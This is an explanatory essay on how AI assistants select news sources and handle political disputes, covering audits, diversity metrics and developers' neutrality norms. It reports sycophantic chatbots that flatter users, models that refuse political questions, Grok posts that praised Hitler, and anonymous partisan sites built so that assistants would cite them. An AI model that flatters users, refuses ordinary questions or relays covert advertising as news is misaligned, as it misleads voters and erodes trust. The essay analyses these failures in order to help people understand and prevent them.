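American journalists use the term "pink slime" for websites that look like local newspapers but exist to promote a party, a practice that predates AI assistants. CJR's *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status* (2024) describes it as a tactic more often associated with conservative groups, but one that has spread across the political spectrum. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) counted at least 51 sites, with names like the Milwaukee Metro Times, that mixed items about local sports teams with stories favouring Democrats. Those sites needed readers or campaigns willing to quote them, whereas a site built for AI assistants only has to appear in the assistant's search results.

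NewsGuard tested how often chatbots cite partisan news sites and published the results in *Politico* on 25 September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard's analysts asked seven chatbots election questions involving 12 partisan sites, six on each side. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the text credited only a partisan site.

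The rates ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok. Each chatbot gave 24 answers, so those rates represent 17 and 7 answers, and the gap between Copilot (54.2%) and Claude (50%) is one answer. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more in that period, so the difference may not reflect a preference in the models.

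NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells reliability ratings for news sites, which its $4.95-a-month browser extension displays inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Others could repeat its count, so this interest is no reason to dismiss it. But the company also chose the questions, and because they involved sites it already had in mind, 48.2% is probably higher than the rate for election questions in general. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes NewsGuard's analysts as writing that voters receive "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries". The figures show which sites the chatbots cited, which is weaker evidence of how slanted the summaries were.

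A single person can build a site that AI assistants cite often. Ben Torres Ezrick used AI to build an election site called the Ballot Brief. In tests by the *Washington Post* in October, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes the newspaper's finding that Claude at first relied on voter guides from nonprofit groups, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. An audit of the sources an assistant cites may therefore be out of date a month later.

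NPR reported the most carefully documented case on 30 October, four days before the election. When its reporters asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, it listed Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) found that the Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. The site belonged to a network of 37 that mostly promoted Democrats. NPR could not find out who ran them, and the House Democrats' campaign arm denied involvement.

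For Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), reporters put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search on 22 and 23 October, and 19 of ChatGPT's answers cited the network. All the sites had been set up about five weeks earlier, on 15 September. They explicitly allowed AI crawlers, published many articles in question-and-answer form, and offered a plain-text list of their articles for AI systems to read.

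The network did best where it had little competition. For five city council candidates in Michigan, ChatGPT cited the same site every time, probably because hardly anyone else had written about them. A slanted answer can also change opinions most in such races. Most of the sites were open about their politics and linked to sources such as congressional voting records, so much of what ChatGPT took from them may have been true. But the sites concealed who was behind them and that their articles were advertising.

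NPR asked each question only once, and a chatbot may give a different answer the next time. Still, the contrast with Google is hard to attribute to chance. Gemini cited none of the sites, though it declined to answer seven of the questions, and none of the sites appeared on the first page of Google Search. In early October, however, at least one of them had ranked above Ballotpedia, an established election reference site, until Google found a policy violation and acted. Google's AI features then benefited from years of work against search spam.

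OpenAI replied that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can make their own judgments, and that the company acts on problems when it learns of them. NPR then ran one of its queries five more times, and ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon every time. A user who followed OpenAI's advice to open the link would have found what looked like a local newspaper.

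## What would a good selection of news sources look like?

OpenAI defended ChatGPT's election answers by saying that the chatbot cites a range of sources. Few people would object to using varied and reliable sources, but a system can't apply those criteria until someone makes them more specific. Ten newspapers with different owners can look diverse even if they all reprinted the same agency report on the tariffs. A statistics office is a reliable source for food prices, but not for whether the tariffs are worth their cost. A developer therefore has to decide how sources should differ and which claims to trust each one for.

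### Four views of what news is for

In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) argues that the right kind of diversity depends on what one thinks democracy requires of citizens. The article is about news organizations' recommender systems, but its four models of democracy also suggest four ways for an assistant to choose sources.

In the liberal view, people should be free to decide what they read. They need enough information to vote and a warning when something serious happens, but they don't have to follow politics every day. A liberal recommender follows users' interests, lets them change its settings and does not nudge them towards worthier subjects. A liberal assistant would give a football fan football news and interrupt only for something like a banking crisis or an approaching election. If the fan asked about tariffs and wanted only the financial press, the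 assistant would use only those sources.

Under the participatory view, democracy needs active citizens, so the news should include what they ought to know as well as what they want to know. It should also represent the main viewpoints in society roughly in proportion to their public support. If a user asked about the tariffs, an assistant following this view would cite the government, the opposition, unions and importers on that basis. It would also explain how a tariff works, and perhaps mention that a public consultation is open.

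On the deliberative view, people form their opinions by weighing them against other people's. Helberger therefore replaces proportional with equal representation, and prefers a calm, rational tone. A deliberative assistant would give a small party's case as much room as the government's. If a user had only ever asked about steel jobs, the assistant might add the exporters' side. To do that, it would need a record of the user's political reading, which a liberal would resist.

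Critical theorists of democracy want the news to challenge injustice and give more space to people it usually leaves out. An assistant that followed this view might begin its answer about tariffs by quoting the angry words of farm workers and small shopkeepers before turning to ministers and economists.

Helberger concludes that there is no gold standard and that news organizations can reasonably choose different models. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) adds that research on recommenders often ignores agonism, the view that lasting conflict is a normal part of democracy. An agonist might object to an assistant that turns every dispute into a compromise.

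Fewer of these models suit a country's main gateway than suit a newspaper. Helberger accepts liberal recommenders only if people can still get political information elsewhere, and liberals also worry about anyone gaining too much power over opinion. A main gateway could weaken those other sources and concentrate that power. A gateway built on the critical model would press one political programme on everybody, including those who reject it, although the model could work as an option that users switch on. The participatory and deliberative models are better defaults, but a developer would still have to choose between proportional and equal representation.

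### Measuring the mix of sources

*Recommenders with a mission* (2020) turned these theories into five measures, and *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) gave all five the same mathematical form. Each measure compares what a system shows with a reference.

| Measure | Reference | What it could test in an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The user's reading history | Whether answers match the topics and difficulty the user is used to |
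| Fragmentation | What other users receive | Whether two people who ask for the news learn about the same events |
| Activation | All available articles | Whether the assistant picks unusually emotional articles |
| Representation | All available articles | Whether some parties or viewpoints appear more than others |
| Alternative voices | All available articles | Whether people from minority groups appear less than others |

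A high score means a large difference from the reference, which can be good or bad. If two users receive entirely different news, a liberal recommender may be working as intended, while a deliberative one has failed.

The calculation starts with the share of each type of source in the selection. Because readers are less likely to see items further down a list, the item in position $r$ has a weight of $1/r$. If $Q$ is the weighted mix of sources in the selection and $P$ is the reference mix, the difference between them is

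$$D(P,Q)=\sqrt{H(M)-\frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}},\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

Here $H(P)=-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$ is the entropy of a mix, which is higher when the mix is more even. The result, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common.

Suppose an assistant can retrieve 100 articles about the tariffs, 80 from left-leaning outlets and 20 from right-leaning ones. Labelling articles by outlet is crude, but it simplifies the arithmetic. Answer A cites three left-leaning articles and then a right-leaning one. Answer B cites two of each, in the order left, right, right, left.

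The four positions have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12% of the total. Answer A's mix is therefore 88% left and 12% right. Answer B's is 60% left and 40% right, even though it cites as many left sources as right ones.

The average of Answer A's mix and the mix of the 100 available articles is 84% left and 16% right. The entropy of this average is 0.6343, and the entropies of the two mixes average 0.6256. The difference is 0.0087, and its square root, about 0.09, is Answer A's score. The same steps give the other scores.

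| Reference mix | Model it fits | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% left, 20% right (as available) | Participatory | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 50% left, 50% right (equal) | Deliberative | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 20% left, 80% right (reversed) | Critical | 0.61 | 0.35 |

Answer A is closer to the available articles, and Answer B is closer to an equal split. The formula doesn't determine which reference a developer should use, so the public learns very little from a diversity score if the company publishes it without the reference. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), which uses the same measures, also notes that no score is good or bad in itself.

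The available articles also may not represent the views of society. Voters might be evenly split while the assistant finds four left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one, because some publishers block AI crawlers and others publish more. The network behind the Kalamazoo Beacon could have shifted the mix of available articles just by publishing more stories about its candidates. Vote shares or audience surveys would be harder to manipulate, though they don't measure the quality of anyone's arguments.

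Another weakness is that the score measures an answer's distance from the mix of available articles but not the direction. An answer that cites only left-leaning outlets scores 0.33. One that cites right-leaning outlets first and last, with left-leaning ones between them, scores 0.35, although it errs toward the right. Short answers also score badly however well their sources are chosen. A single left-leaning citation scores 0.33, and no other single citation would come closer to the mix.

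The $1/r$ weights suit a feed that people scroll through. For searches, Vrijenhoek and colleagues mention weights that fall more slowly with rank, which would make Answer B's mix 56% left and 44% right. Neither set of weights is ideal for an assistant, because the order of citations in a paragraph may not reflect how much the answer relies on each source.

The measures also depend on how well software labels the articles. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested the measures on recommendations from MSN News, their software counted people as "minority voices" if it could not link them to a Wikipedia page. That rule would include many ordinary members of the majority.

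A larger problem is that the measures compare finished articles, but an assistant writes new text. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (Yu, Chi and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 16 media professionals, found that AI tools influence which sources and perspectives reach journalists before they write anything. Versions of a story for different audiences can also leave out different facts.

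### Open web search or an approved list

Diversity scores don't measure reliability, since an answer that cites unreliable sources can still match any reference mix. The simplest ways to handle reliability are to let the model judge the sources it finds on the open web or to restrict it to sources that someone has already checked.

In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods as Iceland prepared for a referendum on whether to resume talks on joining the European Union. They worked with an independent, state-funded information service at the University of Iceland that had not yet relaunched. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once using open web search and once using an archive of about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013. Five social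 science students with a background in EU affairs reviewed 449 of the answers and flagged sources they considered unfit.

| Result | Open web search | Vetted archive |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 91.5% | 48.5% |
| Had at least one flagged source | 35% | 6% |
| Needed only minor edits before publication, among answers that addressed the question | 72% | 87% |

The archive's main drawback was its limited coverage. When it had nothing on a subject, the model usually reported this instead of inventing an answer, as a public service should. But a user who gets no answer half the time will probably go elsewhere. An approved list of active news outlets would cover far more than an archive that ended in 2013, so these figures overstate how much coverage is lost by using approved lists in general.

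The flag rates are not directly comparable, because reviewers could flag archive articles only as outdated and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The web figure is still worrying. Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness. The most common complaints were that a page came from a partisan outlet, that it was an opinion piece, and that the answer cited a second-hand report when the original was available.

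Users could hardly have detected the problem from the writing, since answers with flagged sources were not significantly less fluent or relevant than the others. But most flags reflect one reviewer's opinion, and Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in EU affairs might seem to favour the EU.

The web version performed this way even though its instructions included a list of trusted sites to prefer. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran the questions with and without that list. Trusted sites received 21% of citations with it and 12% without it. A developer who wants the model to use only approved sources would have to enforce the list in the search software.

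None of the 287 web answers cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and its most widely used news source. Counting bad sources would not have revealed this, because reviewers can only flag sources that were cited. An audit therefore also needs a list of the outlets reviewers expect to find.

The model did not always leave out RÚV. In the separate experiment, run within days of the original answers, it cited RÚV 50 times with the trusted list and 50 times without it. The model, questions and search tool were the same, but citations now had to go in a structured list. The audiences of the cited outlets had been to the right of the general population and were now level with it. The researchers can't say whether the format or the timing was responsible. Either way, a routine technical change may alter which news people receive without anyone making an editorial decision.

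The study also shows why a list of whole outlets is too crude. Icelanders generally regard the news site Vísir as politically independent, yet reviewers flagged it eight times. Every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece by a member of the public. Vísir publishes these pieces separately from its news, so an approved list would have to distinguish between the two sections, or the model would have to assess each article.

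Einarsson and colleagues are also wary of approved lists because they concentrate editorial power in whoever maintains them. They would prefer public bodies to measure and disclose how trustworthy their sources are. They also suggest letting users limit a search to certain sites, or having an independent organization label sources so that the institution giving the answer doesn't grade its own sources.

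### Favouring designated news

A prominence rule is a compromise between the open web and an approved list. It keeps every source available but requires a platform to make some easy to find. On British television, the first five channels in the programme guide belong to public service broadcasters such as the BBC and ITV. In return, these broadcasters have obligations that other channels don't, such as quotas for original British programmes.

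The Media Act 2024 extends prominence to public service broadcasters' streaming services, such as BBC iPlayer, on smart TVs, set-top boxes and streaming sticks. The law firm CMS noted in *Government consultation on a new direction for UK media* that the Act would not be fully in force for some time.

In its green paper of June 2026, DCMS proposes to explore a law that would make trustworthy news more prominent on social media, and potentially on video-sharing platforms. National and local newspapers could benefit, as well as the public service broadcasters. The UK Government's *Plans for prominence of trusted news sources on social media* gives the example of publishers appearing nearer the top when people search for news. According to Press Gazette's *News publishers could be made prominent at top of YouTube*, ministers plan to ask companies to do this voluntarily first. The consultation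 closed on 31 August.

These proposals do not cover AI assistants. The prominence section names only social media and video-sharing platforms. The green paper warns that AI news summaries weaken news brands and take readers away from publishers, but it points to the competition rules for Google Search and to work on labelling AI-generated content to address those problems. It also says that any prominence scheme should be able to evolve with advances in AI, so the government could widen it later. Whether the scheme would cover an assistant inside a social network, such as Grok on X, would depend on definitions that nobody has written yet.

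Extending a duty of prominence to assistants would also achieve little for the BBC without an agreement on access. The BBC posts its own videos on social media but tries to keep its articles from AI companies.

A prominence rule would also have a stronger effect in an assistant than in a television guide. Moving one channel to the top of a guide leaves hundreds of others in place. If an answer cites four sources and the first must come from a designated outlet, that outlet receives 48% of the weight in the calculation above. UK Parliament's *The future of news* predicts that AI services will give some news organizations prominence and money while others receive neither. A legal list of designated outlets could make that division permanent.

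### Who decides which news is trustworthy?

The main objection to prominence rules applies equally to approved lists. Enders Analysis' *Prominence for news online* (2026) calls the prominence proposal "a definitional minefield", because quality news is extremely hard to define and someone must decide who chooses it. If ministers influence the choice, they can reward friendly coverage. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, *Media Green Paper*, 2026), a speaker recalled that a Labour MP had urged the culture secretary to consider "reining in GB News". A government that controlled the list of trustworthy news would often face such requests.

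DCMS has not chosen its criteria. It could start with the definition of a recognised news publisher in the Online Safety Act 2023. The definition includes broadcasters, as well as UK-based organizations that mainly publish news produced by several people under editorial control and that have a standards code and a way to handle complaints.

These conditions concern how a publisher works rather than what it says, which makes them harder for a government to abuse. They would probably exclude an anonymous site that appeared five weeks before an election. They would also exclude an excellent one-person newsletter, and admit a newspaper that follows its complaints procedure while misleading its readers every day.

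The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP statement on the Government’s Media Green Paper* (2026) argues that publishers who gain prominence should accept meaningful responsibilities in return, including effective redress for people they harm. Requiring this would strengthen the procedural test, but newspapers that distrust outside regulation might then refuse to join, leaving readers with a less varied selection.

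The objection to a government choosing which news outlets to trust also applies to an AI company. If the company writes its own list, it decides which outlets count as trustworthy for all its users, though nobody elected it. If it has no list, the model and the search engine still favour some outlets, by criteria that may never have been written down. A published test with a way for excluded outlets to appeal is better than either, especially if the company draws on several independent ratings.

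### A rule an assistant could follow

A workable policy would combine parts of all these approaches and apply different tests to different claims. For the tariff question, an assistant should take the figure for the rise in food prices from the statistics office that measured it, then look for independent reporting that explains or challenges the figure. Copies of the same agency report should count as one source. The assistant should search first among publishers that identify their owners, correct their mistakes and separate news from opinion, and then judge each article individually.

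For the question of whether the tariffs are worth their cost, a sensible default reference mix for a main gateway would represent the main positions equally, because a user may ask only once and a proportional selection of four sources could leave out a substantial minority. When a user asks for the day's news, a proportional selection makes more sense, because a news summary has room for more stories and should reflect what is happening in the country. In both cases, the company should publish the reference mix so that others can recalculate the score and challenge the choice.

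If the checked publishers have nothing on a subject, the assistant should search the open web and say so. If the only coverage it finds there of a city council race, for example, comes from sites that hide their owners, the assistant should tell the user that it found no independent reporting and link to the candidates' own statements.

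## How should an assistant answer when people disagree?

An assistant with good sources still has to decide how to answer. On the tariff question, it could state one conclusion, describe several, or decline to go into the politics, and each is the right response to some of what people ask. A political topic usually contains several kinds of question, and an assistant that treats them all alike will get at least one wrong.

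### Settled facts, disputed facts and disputed values

A fact is settled when people who know the evidence no longer seriously disagree about it, even if politicians still do. A disputed fact has a true answer that the evidence doesn't yet establish. A dispute over values is about what matters more, so two people could agree on every fact and still disagree.

Suppose a user asks whether the tariffs made food dearer and whether they were worth it. In this invented case, official figures show that food prices rose 3% in a year, and economists' estimates of the tariffs' contribution run from 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points. Everyone accepts that the tariffs created about 4,000 jobs in steel. A good answer might read:

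> Food costs 3% more than a year ago, according to the statistics office. The tariffs caused part of the rise, probably between 10% and 30% of it. Economists disagree about the amount mainly because they assume shops pass on different shares of the cost. The tariffs also created about 4,000 steel jobs. Supporters think those jobs, and the ability to make steel at home, justify higher prices. Opponents think it is unfair to make every household pay to protect one industry.

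The assistant states the price rise as fact, gives a range for the tariffs' share of it, explains why the range is wide, and leaves the user to judge the tariffs. Writing "critics say food prices have risen" would be false balance. Presenting the midpoint, 0.6 points, as the established figure would hide a disagreement among economists. Writing "the tariffs have failed" would present a judgment about priorities as a finding. Saying only that experts disagree about tariffs would be true but would tell the user almost nothing.

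Even an answer made entirely of facts can favour a side. If 30 million households each spend $6,000 a year on food, a 0.6% rise in food prices costs each of them $36 a year. Together they pay about $1.08 billion, or $270,000 for each steel job. The $36 figure makes the tariffs sound cheap and the $270,000 figure makes them sound absurd, though both describe the same cost. An assistant should give both or neither. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* makes a related complaint about OpenAI's promise that its models will supply "important context", since people who disagree about a subject also disagree about which context is important.

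Some questions of value are settled for practical purposes. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions, which they thought a model should answer directly. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set out several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Both models date from 2024, and GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own, so the exact rates deserve little weight. But the results show that a model can be too balanced on moral questions as well as factual ones.

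### What developers have published

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave. Under the section "Assume an objective point of view", the model should give accurate information without an agenda. Where people disagree, it should describe the significant views fairly and give each attention according to its support and the evidence for it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that under the 2025 version, the model should also present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion when someone asks, and should not help anyone manipulate political views through targeted messages. OpenAI also said that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion.

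In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document it trains Claude on, Anthropic aims for people across the political spectrum to rightly see Claude as fair. Claude should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, stay accurate and complete on sensitive topics, and make the best case for most viewpoints if asked. It should generally keep its political opinions to itself unless someone asks, as most professionals do when dealing with the public. It should also try to represent several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking, but this does not extend to settled facts or values.

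The other large developers have published less. Google says the Gemini app should respond with a range of views when a user asks for an opinion without offering one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated subjects, and that Llama should be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue without favouring either. Meta also counted fewer refusals as progress, and reported that the refusal rate on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% to under 2%.

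Elon Musk's company xAI says it wants Grok to seek the truth, and in mid-2025 its published instructions for Grok emphasized balance less than its competitors' norms did. xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all parties, to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Days after xAI added the last instruction, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and the company apologized and removed the line. Users then noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians. In response, xAI told it not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

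These norms would produce similar answers to many questions, but they set different standards for fairness. OpenAI's wording takes account of each view's support and evidence, so a position that few economists hold would get less space. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as treating opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. That works well when one user wants an essay for the tariffs and another wants one against them, but it gives less guidance on a single news answer, where equally careful treatment need not mean equal space. Meta's "both sides" is the riskiest wording for a news gateway, because in many disputes one side is wrong about the facts, and other disputes have more than two sides.

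The companies also differ over who may turn balance off. Anthropic lets operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, do so, and gives the example of a service that provides one-sided material for debate practice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity as a default that users and developers can override with explicit instructions. OpenAI promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT. The promise covers only OpenAI's own products, so it would not bind a broadcaster or phone maker that built a country's main news assistant on an OpenAI model.

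All of these texts describe intended behavior. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to be up to three months ahead of its models' actual behavior, and Anthropic warns in the web version of *Claude's Constitution* that Claude may not always live up to it. Both companies test their models against these norms, and the results depend heavily on how the tests define balance.

### Is neutrality possible?

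Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue that no assistant can be politically neutral. A moderate position is still a position, and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the wish to be neutral rests on values such as tolerance, which some political movements reject. A developer would also struggle to confirm that its assistant was neutral, because it can't foresee every consequence of an answer or know the intentions of everyone who shaped the model. A model's answers also vary between attempts, so they could be neutral on average while a particular user receives a slanted one.

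Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, and they compare eight ways to do it. The table applies each to the tariffs.

| Approach | What happens when people ask about the tariffs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to discuss them | Users learn nothing, and uneven refusals create a bias of their own |
| Avoidance | It explains what a tariff is and stops there | Users get no answer, and even a bare fact can look like an endorsement |
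| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out every reasonable view | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and weak views may gain credibility |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | The label doesn't cancel the influence |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users, and equivalent questions, alike | It ignores circumstances that matter to the user |
| Reflective neutrality | It adopts the user's own leaning | It reinforces what the user already believes |
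| System transparency | The company publishes the model's known leanings | Users who know about a bias may still be influenced by it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among assistants with different leanings | Contradictory answers confuse people, and unsafe systems may spread |

The last approach, like balance between television channels, can't work for a main news gateway. Reasonable pluralism is closest to what OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models. The term comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who left "reasonable" vague on purpose. A developer can't leave it vague for long, because a user will eventually ask about a borderline view.

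"Neutrality" covers several properties, and a developer can improve each without achieving them all. For example, it can check whether a model writes equally good essays for and against the tariffs, or uses one side's vocabulary more than the other's. This is the best answer to a critic who says that if perfect neutrality doesn't exist, there is nothing to approximate. The table gives the critic some support, since uniform and reflective neutrality are nearly opposites and both count as approximations. Fisher and colleagues quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They also acknowledge that some philosophers defend a narrower kind of neutrality, which concerns only how one justifies a principle and may be achievable.

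The argument about the middle of the spectrum is also weaker than it seems. It applies to an assistant that gives its own opinion on the tariffs, because a moderate opinion is as partisan as any other. But an assistant that accurately reports what supporters and opponents believe doesn't need to find a midpoint. It still has to choose whom to include and what to put first, so the impossibility argument is a good reason to distrust any company that calls its assistant unbiased, but it doesn't excuse a company for not trying to reduce bias.

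### Evidence, public opinion and refusal

Some people think an assistant should follow the evidence, even when the result pleases one party. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, in which case equal treatment would mean using worse sources for one of them. Reporting the midpoint between two claims also rewards exaggeration. If the opposition correctly says that food prices rose 3% and the government says they didn't change, the midpoint is 1.5%. If the government starts saying that prices fell 3%, the midpoint drops to zero, even though the true figure is still 3%.

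An assistant has to judge the evidence, and its judgment may lean one way. Models in the experiment by Khan and colleagues often preferred an article because of the outlet's name. If bias distorted how a model weighed the evidence, the model would present that bias as fact to everyone who used it. This is a serious objection to confident answers without sources, but inventing a balance would not improve the model's judgment. The assistant should say how strong the evidence is and link to it, so that users and outside experts can catch mistakes. It should also acknowledge that evidence can't settle whether steel jobs are worth $36 a year.

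Others would let public opinion set the balance, as in Helberger's participatory model. The advantage is that neither the company nor a panel of experts decides which political views deserve a hearing. But majorities are sometimes wrong about facts. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* criticized the first version of OpenAI's rules on this ground, reading them as letting popular opinion determine both which views get attention and what is true, and asked for a sharper distinction between facts and values. An assistant that was the main gateway to news would also help form the opinions it was supposed to reflect. If it gave a popular policy more space, the policy might become more popular, and the next poll would then justify giving it even more space.

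Defenders of this view can limit it to questions of value, where no expert has special authority. Even there, polls are a better guide to which positions an answer should include than to how much space each should get. If 55% of people favour the tariffs, 35% oppose them and 10% want them only on goods from certain countries, all three positions are common enough to mention. Having fewer supporters doesn't make the opponents' argument weaker.

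Refusal appeals to companies because an assistant that won't discuss politics can't embarrass them with what it says about it. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) warns that canned refusals can cause "erasure harm" and make a system less useful on subjects that may be important. Fisher and colleagues give the example of members of a minority who can't find out what their rights are. If the main gateway refused political questions, people would have to turn to other sources, which they would mostly have stopped using. Refusals can also favor one side, for instance if a model answers questions about one party's scandals but declines those about the other's.

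It is easier to defend a narrower refusal, in which an assistant answers questions about candidates' records and policies but declines to tell people whom to vote for. This would affect few conversations at present. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked where candidates stood on an issue. Someone who wants advice can still name the issues they care about and ask how each candidate has voted on them.

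None of the four positions works for every question, but each has a use. An assistant should follow the evidence on questions of fact. Public opinion can help identify which positions it should describe on questions of values. Refusing is appropriate when a user asks for a personal voting recommendation. The impossibility argument is a reason for the company to publish how it made these choices.

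### Should the answer depend on who asks?

Fisher and colleagues write uniform neutrality as

$$M(x\mid K)\approx M(x\mid L)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $K$ and $L$ are two sets of information about the user, such as their location or politics, and $M$ is the system's answer. If a Democrat and a Republican ask the same question, they should get about the same answer. A system can violate this condition unintentionally. During the 2024 election, Google showed a map of polling places to people who searched for where to vote for Harris but not to those who searched for where to vote for Trump. Google explained that the map had appeared because Harris is also the name of a county in Texas, and fixed the problem.

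A 14-year-old and an economist still need different explanations of a tariff, and a farmer may reasonably want to know about soybean exports. A news assistant should freely adapt its tone, which includes the language, length, level of detail and choice of examples. It should adapt the substance only when the user has clearly asked for it. Adapting the substance means changing which claims the assistant treats as settled, how strong it says the evidence is, or which main positions it mentions.

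OpenAI's policy is nearly the same. A model may adjust its tone and style to hints in the conversation, but only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness and objectivity, which OpenAI says "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". If a user's messages sound conservative, ChatGPT may become more formal or more relaxed to match, but it should not lower its estimate of how much the tariffs raised prices.

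The farmer's answer falls between the two kinds of adaptation, because exports are a matter of substance. The assistant can respect both aims if it personalizes by adding facts and never removes the main ones. The farmer would read about the same 3% rise in food prices, the same range for the tariffs' share and the same dispute over values as everyone else, followed by a paragraph on soybeans.

Anthropic's constitution says that because so many people send Claude similar messages, its responses are more like policies than individual choices. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. Anthropic introduces this exercise mainly for requests that might be harmful, but it also helps with harder questions about news. Among 1,000 people who ask why the tariffs are ruining farmers, some are farmers, some are students, and some are repeating a headline they doubt.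 An answer that assumes they all agree with the premise would serve many of them badly.

The other is a test for manipulation. Anthropic treats it as a warning sign if Claude influences someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover. Suppose an assistant left out the economists' estimates because its memory listed the user as a supporter of the tariffs. Most users, including many who support the tariffs, would be annoyed to learn that. Few would mind learning that the assistant had used shorter sentences for them because they usually read the news on a phone.

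Explicit instructions create a problem when an assistant has a memory. A user who writes "answer as a socialist would" knows the next answer will take a socialist view. But if the assistant stores the request and applies it to every news question for a year, the user may forget about it, and other people in the household may never have known. The assistant should therefore let a stored political preference expire after a while, or mention it whenever it affects an answer.

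### Selective exposure and sycophancy

People also tend to seek information that supports what they already believe, a habit called selective exposure. Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao tested this in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), in which people looked up controversial topics with either an ordinary web search or a conversational system built on a language model. Those who used the conversational system asked more one-sided questions. Their questions were even more one-sided when the researchers gave the system an opinion that matched the user's.

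A model can make this worse through sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Steve Rathje and colleagues tested its effect on political views in three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 2025). Short conversations with a chatbot that agreed with people made their views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased, but considered the challenging one highly biased, so users' impressions are a poor guide to whether an assistant is balanced.

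Rathje and colleagues then separated two parts of the sycophancy, and the result supports the distinction between tone and substance. The change in people's views came from one-sided facts, while their enjoyment came from validation (being told that their opinions were reasonable). A news assistant could therefore be friendly to someone who supports the tariffs and still report the full range of price estimates, with much less risk of making their views more extreme.

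Commercial pressure works against this, because a company that trains its model on users' ratings may end up rewarding it for agreeing with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a days-old update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse bad ideas. The company later explained that it had relied too heavily on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also seen memory make the sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened generally. OpenAI's Model Spec now says the company intends to optimize answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

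Memory gives a sycophantic model more information about the user. Without memory, the model can respond only to clues in the current conversation, but if it has stored two years of political remarks, it could guess what the user wants to hear about a subject they have never raised. The Model Spec doesn't fully cover this risk, because it describes the model, and OpenAI treats memory and custom instructions as separate parts of the product. A company could meet its published norms in tests that use a blank account and still give long-standing users slanted news.

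Many one-sided questions, such as "Why did the tariffs double food prices?", contain a false premise. A good assistant would begin by saying that prices rose 3% and then explain the tariffs' part in that, whereas a sycophantic one would list reasons for the doubling. OpenAI revised its rules for false or unsupported premises in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. When the premise is only incomplete, as in "What damage have the tariffs done?", the assistant should answer the question and add a sentence about the tariffs' effect on steel jobs. Lecturing users about bias would annoy them without telling them more about tariffs.

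### When a government decides what is neutral

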